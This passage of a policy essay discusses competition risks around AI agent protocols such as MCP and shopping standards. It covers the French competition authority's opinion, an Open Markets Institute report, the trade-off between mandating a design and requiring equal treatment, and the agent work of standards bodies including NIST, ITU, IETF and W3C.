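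According to the Autorité de la concurrence, a small shop can use one open protocol to reach several assistants, without negotiating with each company or relying on a single platform. But the great majority of those who commented on governance feared that a dominant company, or a small group including one, would take control of a protocol and impose its terms on everyone else. Some online retailers told the authority that whoever controls the technical standard will control the whole sector.

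That prediction probably goes too far. Anthropic controls much of MCP's development, but OpenAI has still built a larger audience, and Amazon can refuse agents whatever protocol they use. The retailers' fear makes more sense where one company controls both a protocol and access to customers. The opinion describes such a difference between the two main shopping protocols. With Google's, a shop publishes a file on its own website listing what it offers and how customers can pay, whereas with the one from OpenAI and Stripe, it has to apply to join a programme and regularly send in its catalogue. Both protocols are open source, but the operator of the second one's programme can easily refuse a shop when it applies.

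The authority also warns about directories, giving the example of an assistant maker that distributes outside apps only if they don't compete with its own services. This resembles OpenAI's rule on plugins. The authority suggests that clear admission criteria and good documentation would reduce the risk of discrimination.

The recommendations cover most of the ways in which companies can control a protocol.

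| Recommendation | What it could affect |
|---|---|
| Develop shopping standards through transparent, open and collaborative processes, so that no dominant company has excessive control | Authorship and foundation rules |
| Keep standards fully interoperable and as open as security allows | Extensions |
| Watch how assistants select, rank and recommend services | Directories |
| Give outside assistants workable technical and contractual terms, with complete and current documentation | Access |
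| Let users change assistants without losing much information or functionality | Access to memory and other personal data |

The opinion isn't binding. In it, the authority invites companies to improve their terms and promises to monitor the risks, but says the opinion doesn't prejudge any future case. The chapter on standards discusses capture in general and doesn't examine how MCP's maintainers vote. The authority recommends that public authorities fully use existing law before writing new rules, and try guidelines or consultations first if existing law isn't enough. Most of those consulted agreed, because new legislation takes too long for such a fast-moving field.

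The Autorité de la concurrence also wants the Commission to consider extending the DMA to marketplaces where developers rent AI models through cloud companies. On 25 June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, which the authority welcomed. Such a decision could help the maker of a small assistant obtain a model or find customers, but it wouldn't change who writes MCP.

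### The case for earlier intervention and the case against mandates

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is more worried about the companies behind the agents. Its November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, recommends policies to stop AI agents from concentrating economic and political power in a few companies. Colville (2026) presents the report's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. A person might eventually use one agent to shop, read the news and deal with the government. The company that owns the agent could then charge sellers high commissions, favour advertisers or use personal data to set individual prices. Colville thinks these risks are much lower if people can easily switch agents.

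On this argument, distribution and switching matter more than protocol governance. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that can promote those companies' assistants or supply them with data. If this is the main source of power, rules on default assistants and data portability could accomplish much more than a fairer vote on MCP. But the count doesn't show how many people choose an assistant because of those products. The French authority points out that OpenAI and Anthropic became leading companies without controlling the whole chain, although it also finds that built-in assistants make growth expensive for everyone else.

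*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that others worry intervention would slow AI down. This objection is strongest against mandates for a particular design, and MCP's short history supports it. After eight months, MCP's maintainers reduced their first, error-prone method for registering clients to a fallback. If the law had required that method, companies might have had to keep using it until the law changed. Even the DMA's specification procedure takes six months, nearly as long as the method lasted. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a law requiring them would have raised the same problem.

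The US government's order to buy OSI-compliant computers, when users had already begun to settle on TCP/IP, is a warning too.

A regulator can avoid much of the danger of mandating a design that becomes outdated by requiring equal treatment instead. A rule that Google must give other assistants the same access to Android features as Gemini would still make sense after Google replaced every protocol on Android. Such a rule takes more work to enforce, because somebody has to check whether the access is equal and settle disputes about security. An assistant that can read a phone's notifications can also read bank codes and private messages, so Google would have good reason to demand some safeguards. It could also demand more than necessary to make competing assistants inconvenient to use, and a regulator would need technical staff to tell the difference.

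Companies sometimes give other companies access to their products without being ordered to. Perplexity, for example, obtained its own voice command on Samsung phones, according to the French opinion. But Perplexity depends on Samsung's willingness to continue the arrangement, whereas a legal duty would still apply if Samsung brought out a better assistant of its own.

### Public and formal standards bodies

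Formal standards bodies could offer an alternative to having companies or the AAIF write the rules. Several have begun to work on agents.

| Body | What it has produced for agents | Whether vendors use it |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, and a request for comments on their security | There is no specification to use yet |
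| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | It has started to develop standards for agents | Too early to tell |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | General standards for logins and for signing web requests, with newer work on identifying bots | Yes, including in MCP and ChatGPT |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Drafts from community groups, such as WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser | Google began testing WebMCP in Chrome in early 2026 |
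| Ecma International, an industry standards body | A set of standards for communication between agents, published in December 2025 | The main assistants connect to outside tools through MCP instead |

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote trusted adoption of agents and, in its words, to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". As of October, Bucknall and colleagues listed only a concept paper and a request for comments as the initiative's results. NIST could still be influential, since companies often follow its security guidance voluntarily. It also belongs to the AAIF as a non-voting Associate.

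The ITU is a more governmental body, where countries without a large AI company can take part in decisions. But its standardisation arm, then called the CCITT, developed OSI with ISO, and OSI's problems could recur with agents if a committee tries to settle everything before anyone has built a working product. Bucknall and colleagues note that a research academy in China is also writing standards for agents.

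A W3C community group can publish a document without the approval that a web standard requires, so W3C's drafts need to be interpreted with some care. WebMCP, one such draft, has support from people at Google and Microsoft. As happened with HTML, it may reach users through those companies' browsers long before W3C formally adopts it, if W3C ever does.

The IETF has had the most practical influence so far, mainly because companies reuse its older work. MCP's login system builds on OAuth, an IETF standard that lets someone give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. This leaves MCP's maintainers less to decide alone and lets developers use existing software and expertise. But reused specifications can still be implemented badly. The registration method that many MCP servers got wrong was also an IETF specification, published ten years earlier for a different setting.

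Moving MCP to the IETF, where governments have no formal role, would change who writes the standard and how its leaders are chosen. MCP's maintainers would have to give up their final authority, and changes to the protocol would probably take longer. The move would not affect ChatGPT's directory or Slack's limits.

The IETF's newer work could affect access more directly. A working group is developing a way for bots to prove who operates them by digitally signing their web requests. ChatGPT's agent already signs its requests this way. A signature is much harder to fake than the line of text at issue between Amazon and Perplexity, so a shop could admit a particular agent without also admitting impostors. Amazon could also use signatures to recognise and block that agent more reliably.
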